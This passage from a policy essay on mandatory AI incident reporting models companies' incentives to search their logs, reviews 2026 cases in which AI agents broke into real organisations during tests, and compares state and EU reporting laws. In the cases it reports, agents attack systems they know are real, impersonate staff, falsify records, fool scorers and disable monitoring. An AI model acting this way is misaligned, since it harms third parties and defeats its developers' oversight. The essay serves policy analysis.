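| It must report, with audits (q = 0.25, F = 20) | 8 | 5 | 2.4 | Yes |
| It must report, with both | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | Yes |

The duty to report stops the company from looking for incidents. Either a safe harbor or an audit is enough to make it start looking again. With both, the company has more reason to look than it had when reporting was voluntary.

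With these costs and no audits, however, the reporting duty changes the company's decision only if the chance of finding an incident is between about 13 and 29 percent. Below that range, the company wouldn't search even if it could keep the results secret, and above it, the company would search despite the duty. If AI tools cut the cost of a search below 1.4, the company in the example would search without a safe harbor or an audit.

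So far the company has reported everything it finds, but it could instead fix the problem and keep quiet. Suppose auditors are as likely to discover a hidden incident as one the company missed, and the company loses 20 if they discover either. The company then loses 5 on average by hiding an incident and 8 by reporting it, so the audit would get it to search but not to report. By Kaplow and Shavell's rule, the penalty for hiding an incident would have to be at least 32 to change that. A safe harbor that cut the loss from reporting to 3 would also work, even if the penalty stayed at 20. This is a good reason to combine audits with a safe harbor.

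Audits are also less effective if the company can delete the records they rely on. If it deleted enough logs to cut the chance of detection from 25 percent to 10 percent, searching would be worth only 1.8 and the company would stop searching. A law that relied on audits would therefore need to specify which records a company must keep and for how long.

Heavier penalties and more frequent detection don't always produce more disclosure. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye studies sellers who owe buyers damages if they withhold what they know about an asset. When the damages or the chance of detection go up, the sellers in his model disclose less often. The likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. A fine paid to the government wouldn't compensate buyers, so the result may not apply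 to audits of AI companies. Hamdani and Klement, writing about professional firms such as the accountants Arthur Andersen, argue that penalties harsh enough to threaten a firm's survival might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct.

The example leaves out the main purpose of a reporting law, which is to help people outside the company. When the company searches in secret, it can fix its own systems, but other developers don't learn about the flaw and the government can't warn anyone. The example also treats the search as all or nothing, while a real company decides how many logs to read and how carefully. Finally, it assumes the company knows every number in the formula, but real managers would have to guess most of them.

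The formula also assumes that the company is a single decision-maker. An engineer may look for incidents out of curiosity or concern, whatever the lawyers prefer, and may complain publicly if managers ignore the results. Companies also miss incidents for ordinary reasons, such as the poor internal communication at OpenAI in June. No published account suggests that fear of a reporting duty contributed to that failure, and a safe harbor wouldn't have prevented it.

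### Replies to the argument

Supporters of compulsory reporting can answer that companies are already free to say nothing. Congress has not imposed a general duty to report control incidents, and much of what companies share voluntarily is hard for outsiders to assess. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that compares AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear exactly how companies implement and use the Forum's sharing agreement. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI*, argues that the public's knowledge of a serious cyberattack shouldn't depend on a company choosing to disclose it. This is a firmer position than his group, ARI, took in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), which favored voluntary reports to a body at NIST, partly because NIST is not a regulator and has good relations with the industry.

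This is a good answer to the worry that reports would become narrower or replace voluntary accounts. Even a brief compulsory report is an improvement if the company would otherwise have said nothing. But it doesn't answer the worry that companies would search less for faults. A company that is allowed to stay silent can still look for faults and fix them, as the company in the example does until it has to report.

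A common duty would also make disclosure less damaging to a company. Today, a company that discloses an incident can look more dangerous than competitors that have said nothing, which may be part of why OpenAI felt that California had singled it out. If every developer had to report, one more incident would attract less attention. In the example, the company resumes searching once the cost of reporting falls from 8 to just under 5. A common duty could plausibly bring about some of that fall by limiting the damage to the company's reputation, though it wouldn't reduce what a court might award a victim.

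Comparisons between companies could mislead if the government published only the number of incidents, because the company with the best monitors might find the most incidents and look the worst. It would be fairer to also publish how much of its agents' activity each company monitored, so that readers could tell a safe company from an inattentive one.

The most direct reply to the worry that companies will search less is to require them to search. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose the results. In practice, rules that require investigation tend to cover only part of the risk. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of bicycle manufacturers, who have to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A rule for AI companies could similarly require them to search for known kinds of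 escape but not for new ones.

Arlen and Kraakman are more optimistic, arguing that even a poorly specified duty to monitor leads to some monitoring, while strict liability may lead to none. They also point out that courts can assess equipment more easily than human effort. An examiner could easily check whether a developer's logging was on, but would find it harder to judge whether staff had thought properly about an alert, which was where OpenAI failed in June. The law already imposes some duties to look for trouble, such as the requirement, under a line of Delaware cases named after *Caremark*, that directors make some effort to oversee their companies' compliance with the law. Arlen (2023), in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, supports using stronger duties to acquire information in the public interest.

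A duty to report also doesn't have to replace voluntary reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports in one system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also discusses using both thresholds for compulsory reporting and voluntary channels.

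People who accept this combination still disagree about near misses. The Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar proposal to require reports only of high-consequence events, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, would require companies to report near misses too, including those in training and internal use. Kara also wants rules on what data developers must preserve, independent investigations of serious cases, and trials of safe harbors for candid early reports.

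A reporting duty is most likely to discourage companies from searching when the incidents are near misses, because outsiders seldom learn of them. But for the same reason, a government that relies on voluntary reports may never hear about most near misses. Kara's combination seems the better approach, provided that the safe harbor is in place before the duty takes effect. If the duty came first, companies could spend the months before the safe harbor learning how to find fewer near misses.

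## What companies revealed after July 2026, and how late

After OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, other developers had to decide whether to search their own records and whether to publish what they found. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly required either. State and European reporting rules existed, but it was unclear how many such incidents they covered. The disclosures of the next four months are therefore a fair but imperfect test of how well voluntary reporting works.

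### Anthropic's search of its own logs

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and halted the tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three break-ins by its Claude models, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and told the public on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs.

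All three break-ins happened during exercises that Irregular, an outside testing firm, ran for Anthropic. Claude had to break into a machine on a private network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. The model did this in four runs, and each time it eventually recognized that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In the second case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including one at a security company, and the model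 used that company's stolen credentials to get further in. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the attacks. Unlike Hugging Face, they might never have learned who attacked them, so Anthropic's report is much better evidence of voluntary candor than OpenAI's July announcement.

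Because Anthropic published second, it could also compare itself with OpenAI. It praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own incidents differed. It called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay more in the test setup than in the models' behavior. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was more self-critical. It blamed poor operational security but also two alignment problems: the models had apparently explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

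Evidence of the first break-in had therefore been in Anthropic's files for about three months, but the company had no reason to look for it. Once it looked, it found the evidence within two days. In the worked example of a company deciding whether to search its logs, a rival's disclosure would raise p, the company's estimate of its chance of finding something. A rise from 5 percent to 20 percent would be enough to make the company search if it could keep the results private. If it had to report them, it would search only if p exceeded about 29 percent.

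Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and reported a fourth incident in September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four occurred in tests built by the same partner.

### The same fault at Meta and Google

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review. Irregular has since said it notified all the relevant developers in late July, so Meta and Google probably learned of their break-ins because Anthropic had searched for its own.

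On August 5, Meta said publicly that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular called it exactly the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to a Reuters story published in Claims Journal as *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Sources told The Information, a technology news site, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the victim's internal systems. Meta was still investigating, and Reuters gave no date for the break-in or for any notice to the victim.

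Google did not confirm until September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The exercise again involved a fictional company that shared a real one's name. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one system, and entered the other two with credentials it found in a public code repository. It stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google said it had contacted the victims but did not say when. According to Fischer and Presta, it disclosed the break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

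The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google thought the break-ins did not require public disclosure. If Google had already told the victims, an announcement would have added little technical knowledge, because Anthropic had described the fault and Irregular said it had fixed it. But anyone deciding in August how to regulate outside testers would have wanted to know that one testing firm's mistake had let the models of three major developers attack real companies, and the public did not learn this until September.

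Each disclosure also made other companies' silence look worse, much as customers in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis grow suspicious of firms that say nothing. By September, Google was one of the few large developers that had not disclosed a security lapse in testing. That pressure evidently wasn't enough on its own, since Google held out for about seven weeks.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

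After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also searched its older records, reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. By August 12 its security team had documented that an agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The break-in happened on June 18 US time, which was early on June 19 in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

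The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the portal and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. On September 10, OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days after documenting the incident. The company wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public.

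Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it only nine days after the email. The government was slow too, although a message to a senior security official would probably have moved faster. Government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it himself on September 23 and OpenAI apologized several days later, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

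In that apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the government a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized again before a parliamentary committee on October 6. The delay illustrates Healey's point that different reports need different deadlines. A two-sentence notice in mid-August would have let Services Australia start closing the hole a month earlier, and the explanation could have followed.

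The first notice was also inaccurate, despite the delay. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But the company's later public account said the model had retrieved some, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks such incidents.

OpenAI also notified Victoria's health department on September 10, the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on September 18 and the Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said the activity at the institute fell below its disclosure thresholds because the data seemed to be public, but did not say what those thresholds were.

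That line is hard to draw. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found that the Medicare portal's own code sent visitors' queries to a page that required no login. Ciaran Martin told the site it was "still unclear" whether the episode counted as a hack. The Record had not yet seen OpenAI's fuller account, which described the model running commands on the server. A company that sets the threshold in private can settle such doubts in its own favor, and outsiders cannot check whether it applies the threshold consistently.

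### Later accounts from Anthropic and two smaller organizations

Anthropic disclosed more on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases involved visa forms and a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

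The tip had been marked as spam, so the police would probably never have learned on their own that an AI model wrote it. Even so, they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune, and the White House also responded to the report. Companies deciding whether to publish minor incidents will have noticed the reaction. But the police's complaint was reasonable, because a false tip about a murder can waste detectives' time and a prompt warning would have taken Anthropic very little effort.

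The most open exchange involved two much smaller organizations. In October Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. They probed for hidden pages, attempted a common database attack and impersonated Epoch staff by name. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one twice.

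Both organizations published accounts on November 13. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get consent beforehand, monitor actively during a test and report fully afterwards. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, thinks each was candid because it knew the other would publish. He compares the accounts to the ship inspections that insurers paid for long before governments regulated shipping.

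Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence, and the Google case casts doubt on how far the pattern extends. The victims there also knew about the break-ins by the time Google confirmed them, but a newspaper was the first to report them. Epoch studies AI and had strong reasons to publish, but an ordinary company that has just learned of a break-in may prefer to keep it from its customers.

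### How long each step took

The table gives the dates for each case, with dashes for missing dates.

| Incident | It happened | The developer or tester learned of it | The affected party was told | The public heard | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three break-ins | From April | July 24 | July 27, though one victim was still out of reach on July 30 | July 30 | A search that followed OpenAI's announcement |
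| Meta | – | Probably late July | – | August 5 | Unclear, but Anthropic had described the same fault a week before |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | – | – | – | September | A wider search of its transcripts |
| Google, three break-ins | May | Late July | – | September 18 | Questions from The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23 | The prime minister's announcement |
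| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | July | – | About two months later | October 9 | – |
| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | October | During the test | – | November 13 | Each expected the other to publish |

In the three cases with enough dates to compare, the developers took about two to three months to discover the earliest break-ins. Their conduct differed more after that. Anthropic notified victims three days after finding the incidents, while OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia.

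A reporting deadline would shorten only the second delay. OpenAI told Services Australia 84 days after the Medicare break-in, and 55 of those days had passed by the time its security team documented the incident. A 72-hour deadline starting then would have saved 26 days. A deadline would have made no difference to Anthropic's July notices. Anthropic might have caught its April break-in that month if it had monitored the tests as they ran. It now has software that flags unexpected internet access, blocks the action and alerts a person. A duty to monitor, or an audit that tested for monitoring, would have addressed the first, longer delay more directly.

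A law could still have helped in Australia by naming an office to receive the report. OpenAI would not have had to guess whom to tell, and the government would not have had to search for the warning among tips from the public.

### The incidents missing from the record

The table includes only incidents that someone detected and then revealed, so it can't show what share of all incidents these are. Even a developer that searches for incidents may not search everywhere, because a full search is expensive. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at over $500,000 a day. A smaller company might reasonably decide that it can't afford a full search.

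Counting by company is also misleading. Eight of the incidents (four at Anthropic, three at Google and one at Meta) came from tests by the same outside partner, so they are much better evidence about that firm's setup in spring 2026 than about how often agents escape elsewhere.

Outsiders can sometimes find incidents. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, linked OpenAI to agents that had probed the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI told The Record that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. The overlap between two independent searches can help estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose a company has found 20 incidents and an auditor finds 10, of which 5 are on the company's list. The company caught half of the auditor's incidents, which suggests that its 20 are about half of the total, or around 40 incidents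 in all. The true number would probably be higher, because quiet incidents are hard for both to detect. Nobody has published the figures needed to make this calculation for a frontier developer.

These dates also cannot establish whether a legal duty would have worked better. No comparable group of developers had to report every such incident, and the companies acted during an unusual few months when journalists and politicians were asking all of them about break-ins. The best argument for a duty is that Google knew about three break-ins and chose not to announce them. A confidential report would at least have informed the government.

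Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. It searched for embarrassing incidents in July and published them within a week, which counts against the idea that companies avoid finding bad news. But when it started the search, it was probably free to withhold much of what it found. Under a duty to report everything, it might have searched just as hard, or its lawyers might have asked for a narrower review.

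## Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three states had passed laws requiring frontier developers to report certain safety incidents. Only California's was in force, and state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. They define a reportable incident in almost the same words as California's, so they would probably not require a developer to report a similar attack either.

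### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. All these companies must report incidents, but the state can seek penalties only from those with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

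The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behavior and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

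As in the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report to the state needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description and whether the company was using the model internally.

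These reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Officials may first remove what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The public gets only a yearly summary with anonymized totals. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027.

The exemption keeps reports away from journalists and competitors, but nothing in SB 53 stops the attorney general, who enforces it, from using a report against the company that filed it. The penalty for not reporting is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it. A company that thought it had a one-in-four chance of getting caught would expect to lose no more than $250,000 by staying silent, and a candid report could easily cost it more in court.

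Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the California law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, tips from employees and his own suspicions to catch a company that doesn't report.

SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, specifically those who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed it anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports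 with officers and directors every quarter.

But an engineer worried about OpenAI's June alert might have struggled to claim this protection. It applies only if the danger is catastrophic or the company has broken the law, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework. The legislature did consider chilling effects on employees, since a court deciding whether to grant temporary relief must take into account how retaliation might silence others. The law has no similar provision for companies that fear the consequences of reporting.

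### The break-in and the three categories that require harm

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the law required the break-in to be reported. They easily ruled out three of the law's four categories because those require actual harm.

The category for stolen or altered weights does not cover this incident, because the agents took login credentials and private code from Hugging Face and nobody was hurt. The injury requirement is odd, because governments worry about foreign intelligence services stealing models. If one copied a frontier model, this category would require the developer to tell California only if someone was injured as a result.

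The break-in was closer in kind to the catastrophic-harm category, because the law's list of ways a catastrophe could happen includes both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from a developer's control. But the damage was far below $1 billion. Although OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

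Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards did not trigger the law either. The absence of injuries explains most of this, but it is still unclear whether the deception category applied.

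### Deception that increases catastrophic risk

An incident must meet several conditions to fall under the deception category. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by using stolen information to pass its test. But the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

METR later found that agents had falsified some of their records and tried to fool an automated scorer, which makes deception much easier to establish. OpenAI could still argue that the falsifications investigators saw were small, or that a test's scorer is not part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

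California's law excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to bring out the deceptive behavior. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is wrong to say that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also think the exception arguably didn't apply.

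They expect the increase in catastrophic risk to be the hardest condition to satisfy. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of the mass casualties the law is meant to address. But one could reasonably argue that the attack meets the condition, because the condition concerns risk rather than harm. An attack by hundreds of agents that cooperated and defied the limits on them might well change an expert's estimate of what could happen next time.

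But the law does not specify what the increase is measured against or how large it must be. Suppose an expert put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by an escaped model at 1 in 1,000 before July and 2 in 1,000 afterwards. The estimated risk would have doubled but would still be small, and a company's lawyers could disagree with the state in good faith about whether the increase was material. Nobody has a reliable way to produce such estimates either.

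The evidence may also arrive after the deadline. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, so a 15-day reporting period starting then would have ended on August 4, but METR's team was still working at OpenAI on August 16. On August 4, the company could truthfully have said that it did not know whether its agents had deceived it. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce such information, so the duty to report should not depend on a company already having it.

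Snow made the statement before METR published its findings, so the state's conclusion was probably easier to defend on August 10 than at the end of the month. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which may fit the deception category better than the break-in does. Whether this was reportable would depend on how the agents did it and how much it increased the risk of a catastrophe.

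### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had its own definitions and much higher penalties than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopted California's four categories word for word. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Hochul signed S. 8828 on March 27, 2026.

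Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, five days before the Hugging Face attack began. It uses the same four categories. All three laws have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger and exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
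| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
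| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Special protection for employees | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, for large developers |

The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but the event that starts the clock may matter more. A company in California could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has established every element. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough, which makes it harder for a company to delay a report by putting off its conclusion. In all three states, however, a company that never checks its logs will not learn the facts that would start the clock.

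New York's office also has broad power to make rules. It may consider requiring further information, including accounts of what a company learned after an incident, so it could get much more than a date and a short description. It probably could not rewrite the four categories, because they are part of the statute. The act sets no deadline for making rules.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Each large developer will have to hire an independent firm every year to check that it follows its safety framework and to assess its internal controls in detail. The framework must cover how the company identifies critical safety incidents, so a good auditor could test whether the company's monitors work. But the audit covers the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, not its rules on incident reports, so an auditor would not have to check whether the company had reported every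 incident it should have.

### Attempts to change or override the laws

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This was a change from OpenAI's June blueprint, whose reporting duty covered only deployed models, and it would require companies to look for problems as well as report them. In September OpenAI backed four other California bills, including one to create a framework for independent safety assessments and one to set standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

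SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which excluded the Hugging Face attack, so legislators would have to take up that problem on their own initiative.

A New York bill from May, *S. 10456* (2026), would require the state to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. The bill would address a weakness in all three laws, which mostly hold a company to a framework it writes itself.

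IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An order alone cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it. OpenAI and Anthropic would like Congress to do so.

Each state's law lets a company follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own rules if the state finds it at least roughly as strict. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required outside audits, and New York would still require copies of the reports. The federal standard can be a voluntary guidance document, but a company that chose to comply this way would violate state law if it failed to follow the guidance.

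### Why the laws have not tested the chilling effect

A reporting duty can discourage a company from searching for incidents only if the search might find something the company would have to report. In the worked example of a company deciding whether to search its logs, the company had to report everything it found. If the law covers only a share r of those incidents, the value of searching is p(b − rL). With the same numbers (a 20 percent chance p of finding an incident, a benefit b of 15 from fixing it, a reporting cost L of 8 and a search cost of 2), the company searches as long as r is below 62.5 percent, and under SB 53 r seems to have been close to zero.

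We therefore can't conclude from the summer's disclosures that compulsory reporting does no harm. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic searched its logs in July, but the company had little reason to expect that it would have to report what it found. For the same reason, the disclosures provide little evidence about whether companies would stop publishing fuller accounts once they had to file official ones.

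Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state's first yearly summary may not do much to clarify this. If it lists no incidents, that could mean that none occurred, or that companies missed them or chose not to report them. California doesn't require an audit that could show which explanation is correct.

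Another part of the laws may give companies a stronger reason not to look for risks. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty begins only when a company assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to assess less. The laws limit this danger somewhat by requiring each company to describe in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use and to follow that framework, but a company can write a framework that commits it to very little.

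Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law gives some organizations a reason to avoid reporting. This is still a prediction, because the law's reporting duty has not begun. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

### How broad the definition should be

The obvious response to the Hugging Face case is to widen the definition, most simply by removing the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control, as the FRONTIER Act does. Arnold and Llerena support this change and point out that a government hardly needs a report to learn about an incident that has killed people or done a billion dollars of damage.

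A very broad definition would produce many trivial reports, because agents often try to get around restrictions and most attempts fail. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts after July. If one in 100,000 contained a minor attempt, and each attempt was reportable, Anthropic would have to file 4,810 reports. California's emergency office has to review every report, and a serious warning could sit unread among the trivial ones. Anthropic's lawyers would also have to check thousands of statements that someone might later use against the company, which would give it a reason to scan fewer transcripts.

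Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report what is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, new hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures. They think a broader definition is acceptable if the reports are light. Companies could send a brief notice first and details later, and could combine and anonymize less urgent incidents in periodic reports. A regulator could stop requiring reports of a type of incident once it was well understood. Lighter reports could offset a broader duty, because a company has less reason to avoid looking for incidents when each report is less of a burden.

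Companies would still have to judge what counts as "unexpected" behavior, and they could interpret the word as flexibly as "materially increased" risk. It would be better to start with facts an engineer can check on the first day, such as whether an agent reached a network it was not supposed to access, used credentials nobody had given it, or got into someone else's system. A duty to report any unauthorized entry into an outsider's system would have covered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google without producing thousands of reports. It would have missed the June takeover of OpenAI's package service, which stayed inside the company, so a law meant to give early warning would also need to cover the most serious internal escapes.

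## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Union, although California officials concluded that their state's law did not require a report. Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required one. In July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

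### What the law requires, and of whom

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules on these models. Keeping track arguably requires a company to do some searching for incidents, though the Act doesn't say how much.

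A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. For example, the Act doesn't specify how much property damage counts as serious. The word "indirectly" broadens the definition. The European Commission (2025) explained that word in draft guidance on a separate reporting duty, which covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Under that draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, and secondary effects count. The guidance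 doesn't address Article 55, but the two duties share a definition, so the Commission would probably interpret "indirectly" the same way for both.

A break-in that injures nobody does not clearly fall under any of the four harms. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. But the guidelines do not bind companies, and a court could decide that the Commission had added something the legislators left out.

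Companies can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them as two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI has signed the whole code. If its five days began on July 20, when it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, they ended on July 25. A company that hasn't signed must still obey Article 55, but it can argue about what counts as undue delay.

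### Why the break-in may have been reportable

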